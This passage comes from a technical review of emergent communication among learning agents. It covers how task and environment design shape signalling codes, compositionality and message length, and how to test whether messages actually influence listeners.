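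Their speaker instead maps the goal and each candidate string to points in the same space and sends the string closest to the goal. It therefore sends the same string in the same situation from the start. Success moves the string's point closer to the goal's, and failure moves it away. The table gives success rates on new worlds, averaged over three runs. The fixed random code is scripted and assigns an arbitrary string to each task.

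| Missions | Possible tasks | Ordinary policy gradient | Fixed random code | Consistent speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect one object, 3 colours | 3 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect one object, 8 colours | 8 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect up to 3 objects, 8 colours | 24 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect or paint, up to 3 objects, 3 colours | 18 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Collect, paint or bring, up to 3 objects, 3 colours | 27 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.93 |

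The random code succeeded in the first three rows, which shows that unstable speakers were the main obstacle there. Bogin and colleagues attribute its later collapse to the listener's inability to decipher arbitrary strings. The number of strings can't be the whole reason, because the listener handled 24 strings with one mission but failed with 18 when there were two.

In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) went further and trained the speaker without using reward. Each agent learns to compress its own view into a short discrete message from which it can reconstruct that view. The messages therefore carry information before any listener has learned to use them, and the listener faces an ordinary learning problem. They compared this method with three alternatives in three games, over ten runs each. In the first game, each agent must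 name the class of a picture that only its partner sees. In the second, a pair must open a red door and then a blue one. In the third, three agents look for a goal in a maze.

| How the agents learn to send messages | Picture game, reward | Two doors, reward | Finding the goal, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Task reward only | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Task reward with signalling and listening terms | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
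| Autoencoder | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

The terms that Eccles and colleagues designed helped a lot in the doors game but little in the others. Also training the autoencoder's messages on task reward made results worse in the first two games and left them about the same in the third. Training for up to a million iterations did not fix this.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their speakers report what they see without selecting from it, so the method may fail when agents have to be selective. Their channel had 1,024 possible messages. On a narrower channel, a message built to reconstruct the speaker's view can be useless, as in the four-door game with two symbols and the safe payment.

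### Finding the channel first

All these experiments gave agents a channel that always works. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023), the agents have to find the channel. A receiver must leave its room by one of two exits, and only a sender in another room knows which is right. Messages get through only while both agents stand in working phone booths. The right exit earns 1 and the wrong one −0.5, so guessing averages 0.25. The agents gain nothing by walking to the booths until they share a code, which they can't develop without going there.

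Every standard method that Lo and colleagues tried left the agents guessing, including two that used full information about the world during training and one with the influence reward. Their own method has two stages. First, agents earn extra reward in places where the sender's actions affect what the receiver observes, which leads them to the booths. The agents then use DIAL to learn a code. When either stage was removed, the agents went back to guessing.

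This reward also led agents to the reliable booth, whereas a flat bonus for reaching any booth led them to the nearest one, even if it dropped half the messages. However, calculating the reward requires access to the simulator, and the researchers chose when to switch between the stages by trial and error.

### Choices about the world

Each of these remedies changes how agents learn, but a designer can often get the same effect by changing the environment.

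The designer's first choice is how often a message matters. In the 90% game, the trap disappears if both states are equally common, or if a correct act in the rare state earns nine times as much. The designer can also start with equally common states and move to 90% later. A full code remains stable after the change, because an agent that abandons it lowers success from 1 to 0.9. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives an example in which the signal is itself a move with a payoff. A sender picks a move worth 4, 3 or 0, and a receiver earns $\zeta$ for guessing from the move which of two messages the sender holds. A sender that always takes the 4 gets the team $4 + \zeta/2$. Using the 4 for one message and the 3 for the other gives $3.5 + \zeta$, so signalling gives the higher total only if $\zeta$ is above 1.

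Making communication more necessary does not make it easier to learn. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026), four agents had to catch two prey, and the team was penalized whenever an agent tried to catch one alone. At the lowest penalty, communication was not critical. At the two higher penalties, agents without communication failed, but so did two of the four communication methods. The penalty makes messages more necessary, but it also punishes the failed attempts to cooperate from which agents would learn to use them.

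The designer also decides how much reward agents get for staying silent. In the four-door game, the safe option gives a reward of 0.6, so the listener should act on a symbol only if it makes one door more than 60% likely to be correct. Without the safe option, a symbol that makes one door even slightly more likely is useful. But removing all reward for silence can also prevent learning, because agents that never succeed have nothing to learn from. Ideally, a poor code should earn slightly more than silence, and a better code should earn more still. Treasure Hunt rewards agents this way, but many of its teams settled for the poor code.

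A third option is to raise the difficulty in stages. In Bogin and colleagues' grid world, ordinary policy gradient scored 0.91 on the easiest task and 0.05 on the hardest, so a designer could let agents form a code on the easy version before adding colours and missions. *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016) used a curriculum for the switch riddle. With four prisoners, most of the ten runs found strategies that beat announcing on the last day.

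Finally, the listener can be competent from the start. Bogin and colleagues first let both agents learn every task alone with the goal visible, so the listener only had to learn what the strings meant. Chauhan and Bera's warm start went further, with a listener that already acted on a code. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied the extreme case, in which the speaker learns while the listener always makes the best use of the speaker's current messages. They proved that when the two have the same interests, learning leads to informative messages even if the speaker starts out completely uninformative. In their baseline, every stable outcome achieves at least 98% of the possible gain.

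In the game with equal states, such a listener makes the success rate $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|u|$, so the speaker gains from its first small step. In the 90% game, such a listener is not enough, because the best response to a nearly random speaker is still to ignore it, and success stays at 0.9 until the speaker passes the nine-to-one ratio. A listener that already follows some code works better in that game, but the designer should freeze it at first, or it will learn to ignore a new speaker before the speaker has learned the code.

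Feedback after each round also makes the listener learn faster. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), the speaker learns nothing from a failed round, but the listener sees the right answer and learns from it. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) argues that people in conversation usually get no such direct correction. For realism, a designer might let the listener see the outcome only when the world would reveal it, such as when the listener opens a door and finds the room empty.

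### Is the code still emergent?

If researchers add training that encourages agents to signal, one can object that the resulting code did not arise from need. How serious this objection is depends on how much of the code the extra training determines. Eccles and colleagues use terms that do not favour any particular meaning, and they note that most policies satisfying those terms earn little reward. The task still determines which tunnel the finder reports. The autoencoder determines much more of the code. Its speaker describes its view in whatever way allows reconstruction, and the listener's needs never shape the message. Lin and colleagues themselves call it only a partial step towards true communication.

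Training without these aids can also be biased. An entropy bonus above $1/n$ favours silence, as does a world in which one state is far more common than the others.

In some simulations, agents have learned to communicate without such a push. Those in *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) do so while foraging, from reward alone. Ordinary behaviour can also provide an initial bias towards communication. Floreano's robots crowded around food, so their random flashes already indicated where it was, and Quinn's robots backed away from a close partner before any robot used closeness as a signal.

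To test whether a code depends on the bonus term, the researcher can remove the term once the agents are using the channel and keep training. The code should survive if the task supports it, as a full code does in the 90% game. If it fades, the bonus term was sustaining it. Researchers who make claims about how a code originates should also report how often it appears without any help, which was 28% of runs in Treasure Hunt.

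## How the task decides what the signals say

When agents use their channel, their signals depend on which distinctions earn reward. Suppose a speaker and a listener play a reference game with nine objects: a circle, a square and a triangle, each in red, yellow and green. In every round the listener must pick the target from two objects, which always differ in colour. The agents can win every round with three words, one for each colour. A word for "triangle" would not increase their reward, so training never favours one, and the finished code may have no way to mention shape.

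If the program picks the two objects at random, they share a colour a quarter of the time, and the listener then has to guess. The colour code therefore wins 7/8 of the rounds, and adding words for shape would win the other 1/8. Words for shape help more when there are more candidates. If every candidate is equally likely to be the target, a code's chance of success in a round is the number of different messages it assigns to the candidates, divided by the number of candidates. On average, the colour code wins 76% of rounds with three candidates, 57% with five and 33% with all nine.

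The reward sets a minimum on how much information the signals must carry, but no maximum. When the colours always differ, a code with nine words, one per object, also wins every round, and the extra words don't reduce the reward if messages carry no penalty. Something other than the reward therefore determines which of the two codes a pair ends up with.

### Three ways for a code to be good

A code is informative to the extent that the listener can recover the speaker's private knowledge from it. It is efficient if it uses no more symbols than that requires and gives the most common meanings the shortest messages. It is compositional if the parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning, as in "red triangle", so that a listener who knows the parts can understand new combinations.

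A code can have one of these properties without the others. If the agents have three symbols and send two per round, they have nine possible messages for nine objects, which combine three colours with three shapes. There are $9! = 362{,}880$ ways to give every object its own message, and the agents win every round with any of them, whatever the candidates are. Only 72 of these codes, or one in 5,040, use one position for colour and the other for shape, because the speaker can put either first, and there are six ways to match the symbols to the colours and six to match them to the shapes. If the agents have nine symbols, they can name each object with a single symbol, which is shorter than any two-part message, so the more efficient code is less compositional.

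### Talking about noise

Agents can also win without naming anything in the picture. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt the photograph game from the early deep-learning work, using 463 concepts such as beaver and bayonet, 100 training photographs of each and 100 symbols. In one version, speaker and listener see the same two photographs. In the other, they see different photographs of the same two concepts, which should encourage them to develop a word for "beaver". Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the agents on pairs of vectors filled with random numbers, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

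| Trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

With two candidates, the listener needs only one bit to pick the target. The agents can settle on almost any measurable quantity, such as overall brightness, and use one symbol for "the target has more of it" and another for "the target has less". Two noise vectors differ on such a quantity just as two images of real objects do. To test whether the agents were making this kind of comparison, Bouchacourt and Baroni took 1,000 noise pairs and swapped which one was the target. The speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs.

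The agents' internal representations support the same conclusion. By the end of training, the speaker and listener agreed almost perfectly on which pictures resembled each other (a correlation of 0.98), but they agreed much less with the image-recognition network that supplied their input (0.33). Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in that network but −0.27 in the speaker, whereas the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 in the network to 0.94 in the speaker.

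Training with different photographs helped a little. Those agents scored 83% on unseen pairs of different photographs, against 72% for agents trained with shared photographs. But only 19 of 100 runs learned the game with different photographs, against 96 for the game with shared ones. The agents' success on noise shows that they could win without concepts, but it doesn't show that they never used any.

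### A code with reusable parts

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked for compositional codes in a game they call Task & Talk. Its 64 objects combine four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. An answerer sees one object. A questioner must name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and only the questioner knows which two. The agents take turns sending one symbol each for two rounds. They earn 1 if both attributes are right and lose 10 otherwise.

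Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. All three versions below reached 100% on the training objects.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer has memory | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the question and used its two turns to send a code name for the object. The agents failed on new objects because these had no code names. With three questions and twelve answers, the questioner used its first turn to say which pair of attributes it wanted, and the answerer used both of its turns to pick out one of the 16 combinations, even though there were enough symbols for one question per attribute and one answer per value. The answerer's second symbol therefore meant nothing without its first.

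Only the most restricted version produced signals with reusable parts. X asked for colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and the answer 1 meant blue after X and triangle after Y. Four answers over two turns make 16 possible replies, and there are 16 combinations of values to report, so the replies can't carry any other information. If the questioner sends X and Y when it needs colour and shape, the reply to Y can depend only on those two attributes. If it sends Y and Z when it needs shape and style, the reply to Y can depend only on shape and style. An answerer that doesn't remember earlier turns can't tell these cases apart when it receives Y, so its reply can depend only on shape.

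The compositional code therefore emerged because the agents had a smaller vocabulary and a weaker memory, while the rules of the game stayed the same. Kottur and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the memory together in the last step, so their results do not show how much each contributed. They also tested the agents on only about 13 new objects.

### Sets instead of single objects

Another approach is to change what the speaker has to get across. If the target is a blue circle, a winning message could mean "blue circle" or just "blue", and playing more rounds with single targets won't show which. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, therefore gave the speaker ten target pictures that shared a concept, such as "blue", along with ten distractors, and the listener had to pick out the targets. In one game, both agents saw the same pictures. In another, each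 saw different examples of the concept, so the speaker had to describe the category well enough for the listener to recognise members the speaker had never seen. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a set can also illustrate "red or blue", which no single object can.

The pictures showed simple coloured shapes. Guessing would sort half of them correctly. The last column shows how uncertain someone who already knows the concept would still be about the speaker's message.

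| Game | Correct, familiar concepts | Correct, new concepts | Uncertainty about the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 97% | 98% | 7.3 bits |
| Set, same pictures | 92% | 87% | 3.9 bits |
| Set, separate pictures | 88% | 75% | 2.4 bits |

Agents in the single-object game scored highest and had the least regular code. Their 7.3 bits correspond to about 160 equally likely messages for the same concept, compared with about five for agents with separate pictures. Presumably the messages varied with incidental details such as the exact shade. Mu and Goodman saw the same ordering with bird photographs, though the differences were smaller. They also found that larger sets led speakers to send more similar messages for similar concepts.

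The codes also transferred differently between games. Agents trained on single objects scored 56% and 50% on the two set games, even when the test used only combinations of colour and shape from their training game. Agents trained on sets with separate pictures scored 83% on single objects.

### Separate views and longer line-ups

Separate views matter more when the message has to describe how objects stand to each other. In Feng, An and Lu (2024), in *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication*, each picture shows two of five shapes in one of four arrangements, such as one above the other. That makes 100 combinations, of which 20 appear only in the test. During training the listener picks from 32 pictures. Feng and colleagues compared three kinds of training:

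- one fixed picture per combination;
- varied pictures, with speaker and listener looking at the same one;
- varied pictures, with a separately generated one for each agent, so that size, rotation and position differ and only the shapes and their arrangement match.

Feng and colleagues tested all the agents on separately generated pictures. Agents trained on such pictures picked the right one of 20 nearly 80% of the time, while the others did poorly. The researchers then froze the speakers and trained new listeners to name the combination from the message alone. The listeners were right 90.8% of the time with speakers trained on separate pictures, 32.8% with speakers trained on fixed pictures and 31.8% with speakers trained on shared, varied pictures. Varying the pictures did not help when both agents saw the same one, because they could still use its pixels.

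A designer can remove this pressure by accident. In a further test, Feng and colleagues gave the agents an image encoder already trained to treat pictures of the same combination as alike. These agents did well in training but generalised worse than agents that learned to process images from scratch. Feng and colleagues suggest that the encoder made the two views nearly identical again, so the agents could go back to communicating about details.

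In Bouchacourt and Baroni's game, using separate photographs was not enough to produce concepts, most likely because the listener had only two candidates. A rough comparison on one quantity can tell two pictures apart, but not 32. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the number of candidates, using photographs from the large ImageNet collection. Agents trained with 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates all scored above 99.7% when tested with 16, which was too easy a test to show the difference between them. When tested with 1,024 candidates, the same agents scored 87.36%, 93.25% and 96.09%, respectively. A listener needs at least 4 bits to pick one picture out of 16 and at least 10 to pick one out of 1,024.

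The harder game was also harder to train, with average training accuracy falling from 98.9% with 20 candidates to 76.0% with 1,024, and runs varying widely. Chaabouni and colleagues then added a term that keeps the speaker from changing its policy too fast, which brought the 1,024-candidate runs to 98.3%. Both agents see the same photograph of the target in this game, so the higher scores mean that messages carried more detail, but not necessarily detail that people would mention.

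### Ambiguous words that work

A code can also omit information that the surroundings supply. In *Context-Dependent Communication Under Environmental Constraints*, Główka, Zubek and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023) used nine objects (three shapes in three colours) and drew three at random as candidates each round. Some speakers saw all three candidates and others saw only the target. The listener scored each candidate against the signal separately and chose the best match, so it could not reason about why the speaker had chosen that signal for that set of candidates.

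With no penalty for extra words, both kinds of speaker developed codes in which each signal referred to one object. Główka and colleagues then reduced the agents' score in proportion to the size of the vocabulary they used. Under the heavier penalty, speakers that could see the candidates used only four signals in nine out of ten runs. One signal covered all triangles. Another covered red circles, yellow squares and sometimes green circles and green squares, a group with nothing in common.

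From the signal alone, a listener choosing among all nine objects could have been right between 49% and 78% of the time, depending on the condition, but with three candidates the pairs scored above 88%. Part of the gain comes from having fewer candidates. But by the rule for the colour code, the best possible four-signal code that ignores the other candidates would score about 84%, so these speakers must have been adapting their signals to them. In one run, the speaker always sent the same signal for a yellow triangle unless a green triangle was also present, when it sent a different signal about half the time.

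People also fit their signals to the task. Główka and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Winters and colleagues had pairs of participants invent signs for objects. When all the objects in a round were the same colour and the sender could see them, the invented languages left colour out. When the objects were random, the signs worked in any context.

### When messages are free

Of the changes so far, only the vocabulary penalty gives agents a reason to be brief. In every human language that linguists have studied, frequent words tend to be short, a regularity known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) tested whether a speaker and listener would reproduce it. The speaker had to transmit one of 1,000 meanings, the most common of which came up 13% of the time, in a string of up to 30 symbols.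 Among the pairs that succeeded, nearly all messages were close to the maximum length, and the most common meanings had the longest messages.

The bias toward long messages came from the listener. Untrained speakers produced strings much like random typing, with no preference for long ones. But when Chaabouni and colleagues fed various codes to untrained listeners, the long emergent messages left the listeners' internal states furthest apart, which makes messages easier to distinguish. Since the speaker faced no penalty for length, the messages became long, as the listener's bias favored. Chaabouni and colleagues cite an experiment by Kanwal and colleagues (2017) in which people also chose longer words when these took no more effort.

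Penalizing each symbol restored Zipf's pattern, but fewer runs succeeded, and none did when the penalty was large enough. Early messages carry little information, so penalizing them removes the strings the agents need to experiment with.

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, first measured how much of the long messages the listener used by replacing one symbol at a time with a random one and recording whether the listener's guess changed. Only 11% of the symbols, about 3.3 per message, affected the guess, and they all came at the end, so cutting off the end of such a message removes the part that carries the meaning.

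Their remedy has two parts. An "impatient" listener guesses after every symbol and is penalised for each wrong guess, so information helps most at the start of the message. A "lazy" speaker is penalised for length, but only once the pair communicates well. The penalty per symbol is the success rate raised to the 45th power and divided by 10, so it grows about seventyfold as success rises from 90% to 99%. The table gives the average message length, weighted by how often each meaning occurs, for the same alphabet size and maximum length.

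| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Free messages | 29.9 |
| Constant penalty per symbol | 7.2 |
| Lazy speaker and impatient listener | 3.8 |
| Average of four human languages | 3.6 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |

Both changes were necessary. With an ordinary listener, the lazy speaker did not shorten its messages at all, because shorter messages lowered accuracy, which switched the penalty off again. The impatient listener with an ordinary speaker produced Zipf's pattern, but messages stayed at around 20 symbols.

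### Paying with time

Rita and colleagues had to add a pressure for brevity to the training. In *Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022), that pressure comes from the environment. A speaker sees a whole maze, including the goal in one of its corners, and a listener has to walk to the goal. The listener sees either nothing of the maze or only the three cells in front of it. In the standard version, the speaker sends one symbol at every step. In the "situated" version, the listener receives a message only if it asks, and it has to stand still for a step to ask.

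When messages carried no penalty, the pairs solved the maze and the speaker sent a message at every step. With a constant penalty of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 per message, few pairs learned to reach the goal reliably, because speakers stopped sending messages before the pair had developed a code. A penalty that started at zero and rose in stages avoided this but hardly reduced the number of messages, since pairs with a working code seldom changed it. When asking used up a move, listeners learned to reach the goal as reliably as they did with no penalty. Listeners with a view of the next cells and no memory asked 2.06 times per episode on average, against a minimum of two, one for each junction. Those with no view asked 9.76 times, against a minimum of nine.

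The discount factor probably explains part of the difference. In this maze it is 0.99, so each step of delay reduces the listener's expected reward by 1%. Before the agents can solve the maze, that reward is close to zero, so they lose almost nothing by asking. The loss grows as they improve, whereas a constant penalty of 0.05 would apply from the first message and take away almost half of the reward over the nine steps of a perfect run.

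Time also affected what the messages conveyed. Kalinowska and colleagues let the speaker send a single symbol at the start, which the listener then heard throughout. Four non-blank symbols are enough to identify four corners, yet even the best pairs took 12 steps instead of 9. Their symbol gave only half of the corner's position, such as left or right but not top or bottom. The three extra steps reduced the reward by only about 3%, so the missing half was worth very little. In two other mazes, listeners that had to ask sometimes took slightly longer routes than listeners that heard everything, which suggests that some of them asked too seldom.

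### People inventing signs

Experiments with human pairs avoid the peculiarities of neural networks. Nölle, Staib and colleagues, in *Environmental and Social Factors Motivate the Emergence of Systematic Categories and Signs*, asked pairs to communicate about drawings of characters using silent gestures. Participants could mime a distinctive feature, such as a particular hat, or use one gesture for all characters with the same trait, such as being female or having a pet. The researchers varied how evenly a trait divided the 14 characters. A trait that splits them 7 to 7 distinguishes two randomly chosen characters 54% of the time, compared with 44% for a 10 to 4 split. Participants were more likely to develop a regular gesture for the more useful trait.

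A second experiment used 32 characters and tested displacement, which means referring to things that are absent in space or time. Pairs who could gesture only after the pictures had been gone for three seconds used more systematic gestures than pairs who could see the pictures. Nölle and colleagues also varied whether the characters stayed the same from trial to trial. With a fixed set, participants became less systematic as they grew used to it. With a random new selection each time, they were still becoming more systematic when the experiment ended.

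The surroundings do not fully determine the signals, however. In *How language adapts to the environment*, Nölle had pairs of people find things together in a virtual forest or on a virtual mountain slope. English speakers used "left" and "right" less on the slope, where they could say "uphill" instead. But when pairs had to invent a visual code for the same kind of game, they overwhelmingly built it around the viewer's own left and right, even on the slope. Nölle suggests that the task and the participants' native language may explain this. Untrained networks have no native language, but the listeners' initial bias toward long strings is comparable.

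### Do richer tasks make codes more like language?

Much of this work rests on the hope that a richer task will make agents talk more like people. Chaabouni and colleagues argued in 2022 that larger datasets, harder games and bigger populations are necessary for agents that can interact with people. Whether the evidence supports this depends on the property of language in question.

A richer task does make codes more informative, because when there are more distinctions to make, codes that miss them earn less reward. Richness seems to matter little for efficiency, since a larger set of candidates gives agents more to say but no reason to say it briefly. Short codes appeared when agents were penalized for length or time, even in a world as simple as Kalinowska's maze. Rita and colleagues' codes match human word lengths, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose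 the training terms with that match in mind, and other pressures could have produced the same averages in people.

The evidence on composition is mixed. Mu and Goodman trained a separate program to build messages for combinations such as "red and triangle" from the messages for "red" and "triangle". On combinations the program had not seen, listeners in the separate-pictures game sorted 70% of pictures correctly using its messages, compared with 84% using the speaker's own messages and 56% using the speaker's message for the most similar other concept. The speaker's messages therefore had some structure, but not the kind English has. For example, one speaker's message for "yellow and triangle" combined symbols from its messages for both words, while its message for "green and triangle" used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle".

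In the 2022 experiments, the speaker could send any of $20^{10}$ messages, about ten trillion, for 1.4 million photographs, so it was under no pressure to reuse parts of messages. Larger populations brought little or no systematic benefit. A standard score for compositionality did not correlate with how well codes handled new images, though such scores have problems.

The results may be mixed partly because, in most of these experiments, agents meet new combinations only in the final test, after learning has stopped. They therefore get no extra reward while learning for developing a code that can handle new combinations. A designer could instead keep introducing unfamiliar combinations during training, much as Nölle and colleagues did with the changing characters.

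## How to tell whether agents are communicating

A researcher has to establish that agents use a code before asking how closely it resembles human language. Papers usually show either that teams with a channel score higher than teams without one, or that the messages follow a pattern, such as a symbol that the speaker sends mostly when it sees red objects. Both can happen without communication. A channel gives each network more inputs and outputs, which can raise the score even if the agents learn nothing from each other's messages. A pattern shows only how the speaker behaves, and the listener may be ignoring the messages.

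Lowe and colleagues point out that the score in a reference game is good evidence of communication, because the agents do nothing but send and read messages. When agents also act in a world, Lowe and colleagues still count a gain in score from adding a channel as sufficient evidence. That holds only if the teams with and without the channel are otherwise alike.

### Messages that affected nobody

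Lowe and colleagues studied small games in which two agents act at the same time, each choosing from two, four or eight actions. Each agent has a payoff table listing its reward for every combination of actions, and both agents see both tables. The agents' interests overlap only partly. Before they act, one agent, picked at random, sends a symbol and the other replies. There are slightly more symbols than actions, and agents are not penalized for sending messages.

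When the payoffs never changed, the agents didn't learn to communicate. They usually settled on one action each, so there was nothing to announce. Lowe and colleagues then drew new random payoffs every round, which made a partner's choice harder to predict, and the messages began to look meaningful. The researchers measured this by speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

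$$\text{SC} = \sum_a \sum_m p(a,m) \log \frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

This measure is zero if the message gives no information about the action. With two actions it was 0.187, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Plots of the trained policies showed one agent clearly announcing its next move.

The researchers then trained new agents, replacing each message with a random symbol before any agent saw it. The table gives speaker consistency for the messages the agents tried to send.

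| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Every message replaced at random | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The agents appeared to signal just as much when no other agent could hear them, and they earned about the same reward (1.42 against 1.43 with two actions). This happened because one set of hidden layers fed both the action and the message. To choose good actions, those layers learned to sort payoff tables by the best action, so even an untrained message output tended to produce different symbols for different intended actions. Giving messages their own network removed most of the effect.

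The messages seem to have been of little use to the other agent, even as accidental hints. When Lowe and colleagues trained a separate network to predict an agent's action, it did about as well without the message as with it, because the action was mostly predictable from the payoffs. Checking the environment would have suggested this in advance, since a speaker's only private information was its own next move.

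### The causal influence of a message

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues intervene. They hold the listener's situation fixed, feed it each possible message in turn and record how its action probabilities change. If the speaker would send $m$ with probability $p(m)$ in that situation, and the listener then takes action $a$ with probability $p(a \mid m)$, the causal influence is

$$\sum_m p(m) \sum_a p(a \mid m) \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)}, \qquad p(a) = \sum_m p(m)\,p(a \mid m),$$

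averaged over many situations.

Suppose a listener stands before two doors, and the speaker sends A or B with equal probability. After A, the listener opens the left door with probability 0.9, and after B with probability 0.1. Overall it opens the left door half the time. Message A contributes

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.763 - 0.232 = 0.531,$$

and B contributes the same by symmetry, so the influence is 0.531 bits. A listener that always obeyed would score 1 bit. One that opened the left door 90% of the time whatever it heard would score 0. The result also depends on the speaker. If it sends A nine times in ten, the same listener's score drops to 0.21 bits.

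Holding the situation fixed matters because pooling different games can hide a message's influence. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, pools messages and listeners' actions from all games. Suppose message A means "the door under the lamp", message B means "the other door", and the lamp hangs over the left and right doors equally often. A listener that always follows the messages goes left after half of the As and half of the Bs, so instantaneous coordination is 0, even though the message's influence within any one game is 1 bit.

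Messages had almost no influence in the games with random payoffs. The lowest values Lowe and colleagues report equal the natural logarithm of the number of symbols, where their printed formula would give zero, so their figures seem to include that constant. Without it, the average influence is about 0.03 bits with two actions, under 0.01 with four, and too small to measure with eight.

Pooling data across different situations can also make an agent seem to respond to messages when it doesn't. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) trained two agents to occupy two goals on a small grid, with one bit to send at each step. Agent 1 moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% of the time after a 1, which the researchers took as evidence that the bit influenced the move. But both agents saw the whole grid, so the bit and the move could both depend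 on where the goals were, which could produce this difference even if agent 1 ignored the bit. When the researchers fixed every message at 0, success fell from 89.4% to 88.6%. They took this as confirmation, but distinguishing such a small drop from chance would require roughly 12,000 test episodes in each condition.

The version of causal influence above covers only the listener's next action, although a message may matter many steps later. Tessera and colleagues instead measure how much one agent's whole past helps to predict another's next action, averaged over an episode. This catches delayed effects, but it doesn't separate the effects of a partner's messages from those of its movements. The measure is easiest to interpret in the Speaker-Listener task, where the speaker cannot move and can affect the listener only through the communication channel. In that task, the other agent's past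 accounted for more than 15% of the uncertainty about an agent's next action, the highest share in the three tasks they compared.

Messages that influence an agent also don't necessarily help it. Chauhan and Bera's ground vehicles, for example, followed the codes of unfamiliar partners and did worse than if they had ignored them. Peters (2025) argues in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems* that measuring influence rewards following orders and misses an agent's ability to assess a message and reject it.

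### How experiments mislead

A team with a channel can outscore a silent team because its network is larger or does more computation. The fairest silent baseline therefore has the same network, with blanks where the messages would go. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) applies the same principle to teams of language models, which answer a question, read one another's messages and revise. Its control group can also revise but receives no messages. If the control group had kept its first answers, any gain from a second attempt would have been attributed to communication.

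Messages can also serve as the speaker's own memory. If the program feeds an agent's messages back to it, a network without memory can use them to store information, and its score can rise even if its partner receives nothing. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) does this on purpose and compares these agents with agents that don't receive their own messages. When this feedback isn't being studied, a designer can turn it off or give memory to the baseline team, which has no channel. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), where two agents choose a tool to use on a fruit, memory alone improved the scores of agents without a channel. Those agents also used the choice to stop or continue the game as a crude signal, so the baseline still included some communication.

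Shared layers produce the false signalling in the payoff games. They don't raise the score, but they can make a useless channel look busy.

A silent team may also be able to solve the task. Agents won some StarCraft maps by routine, and Tessera and colleagues found that agents with no observations, not even the time step, earned a fair amount of reward in several settings of MaBrax, a benchmark where several agents control parts of one simulated body. If a researcher adds a channel to such a task, the team can score well while sending regular messages it doesn't need.

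The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed run that the agents had no reason to communicate. A weak learning method can fail to find a code that the environment would reward, as happened with Chauhan and Bera's two robot arms.

### A procedure, with invented numbers

These errors are easier to catch in a fixed order, starting before the agents learn any code.

1. Train the silent baseline with the same network, a memory and as much tuning as the other teams will get. Try more than one learning algorithm and keep the best result, because the value of communication compares the best teams.
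2. Train a team with an oracle channel. If it barely beats the silent team, change the environment before going further.
3. Train a listener with a scripted sender that uses the real channel, with the same symbols and the same delay. If it falls far short of the oracle, the channel is too narrow or too slow.
4. Train the learned sender from scratch with many random seeds.
5. Scramble the messages of the trained teams by giving each listener a message from a different episode, and compute the causal influence.
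6. Pair speakers with listeners from other runs.
7. Report every run as well as the average.

The oracle should give the listener information in a form the listener can use. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that sent each other their raw observations did worse than agents that sent short descriptions, although the raw observations contained more information. An oracle that supplies raw data can therefore lead to an underestimate of the best performance possible with communication.

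The silent baseline is still needed alongside scrambling, because a team trained with a channel may depend on messages that it could have learned to do without. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) acknowledges this limitation of its own test, which cuts the channel while the agents act but not while they learn. Lowe and colleagues also note that a network can fail simply because its input looks unfamiliar, for example when every message becomes zero. Messages taken from other episodes are at least of a kind the network has seen.

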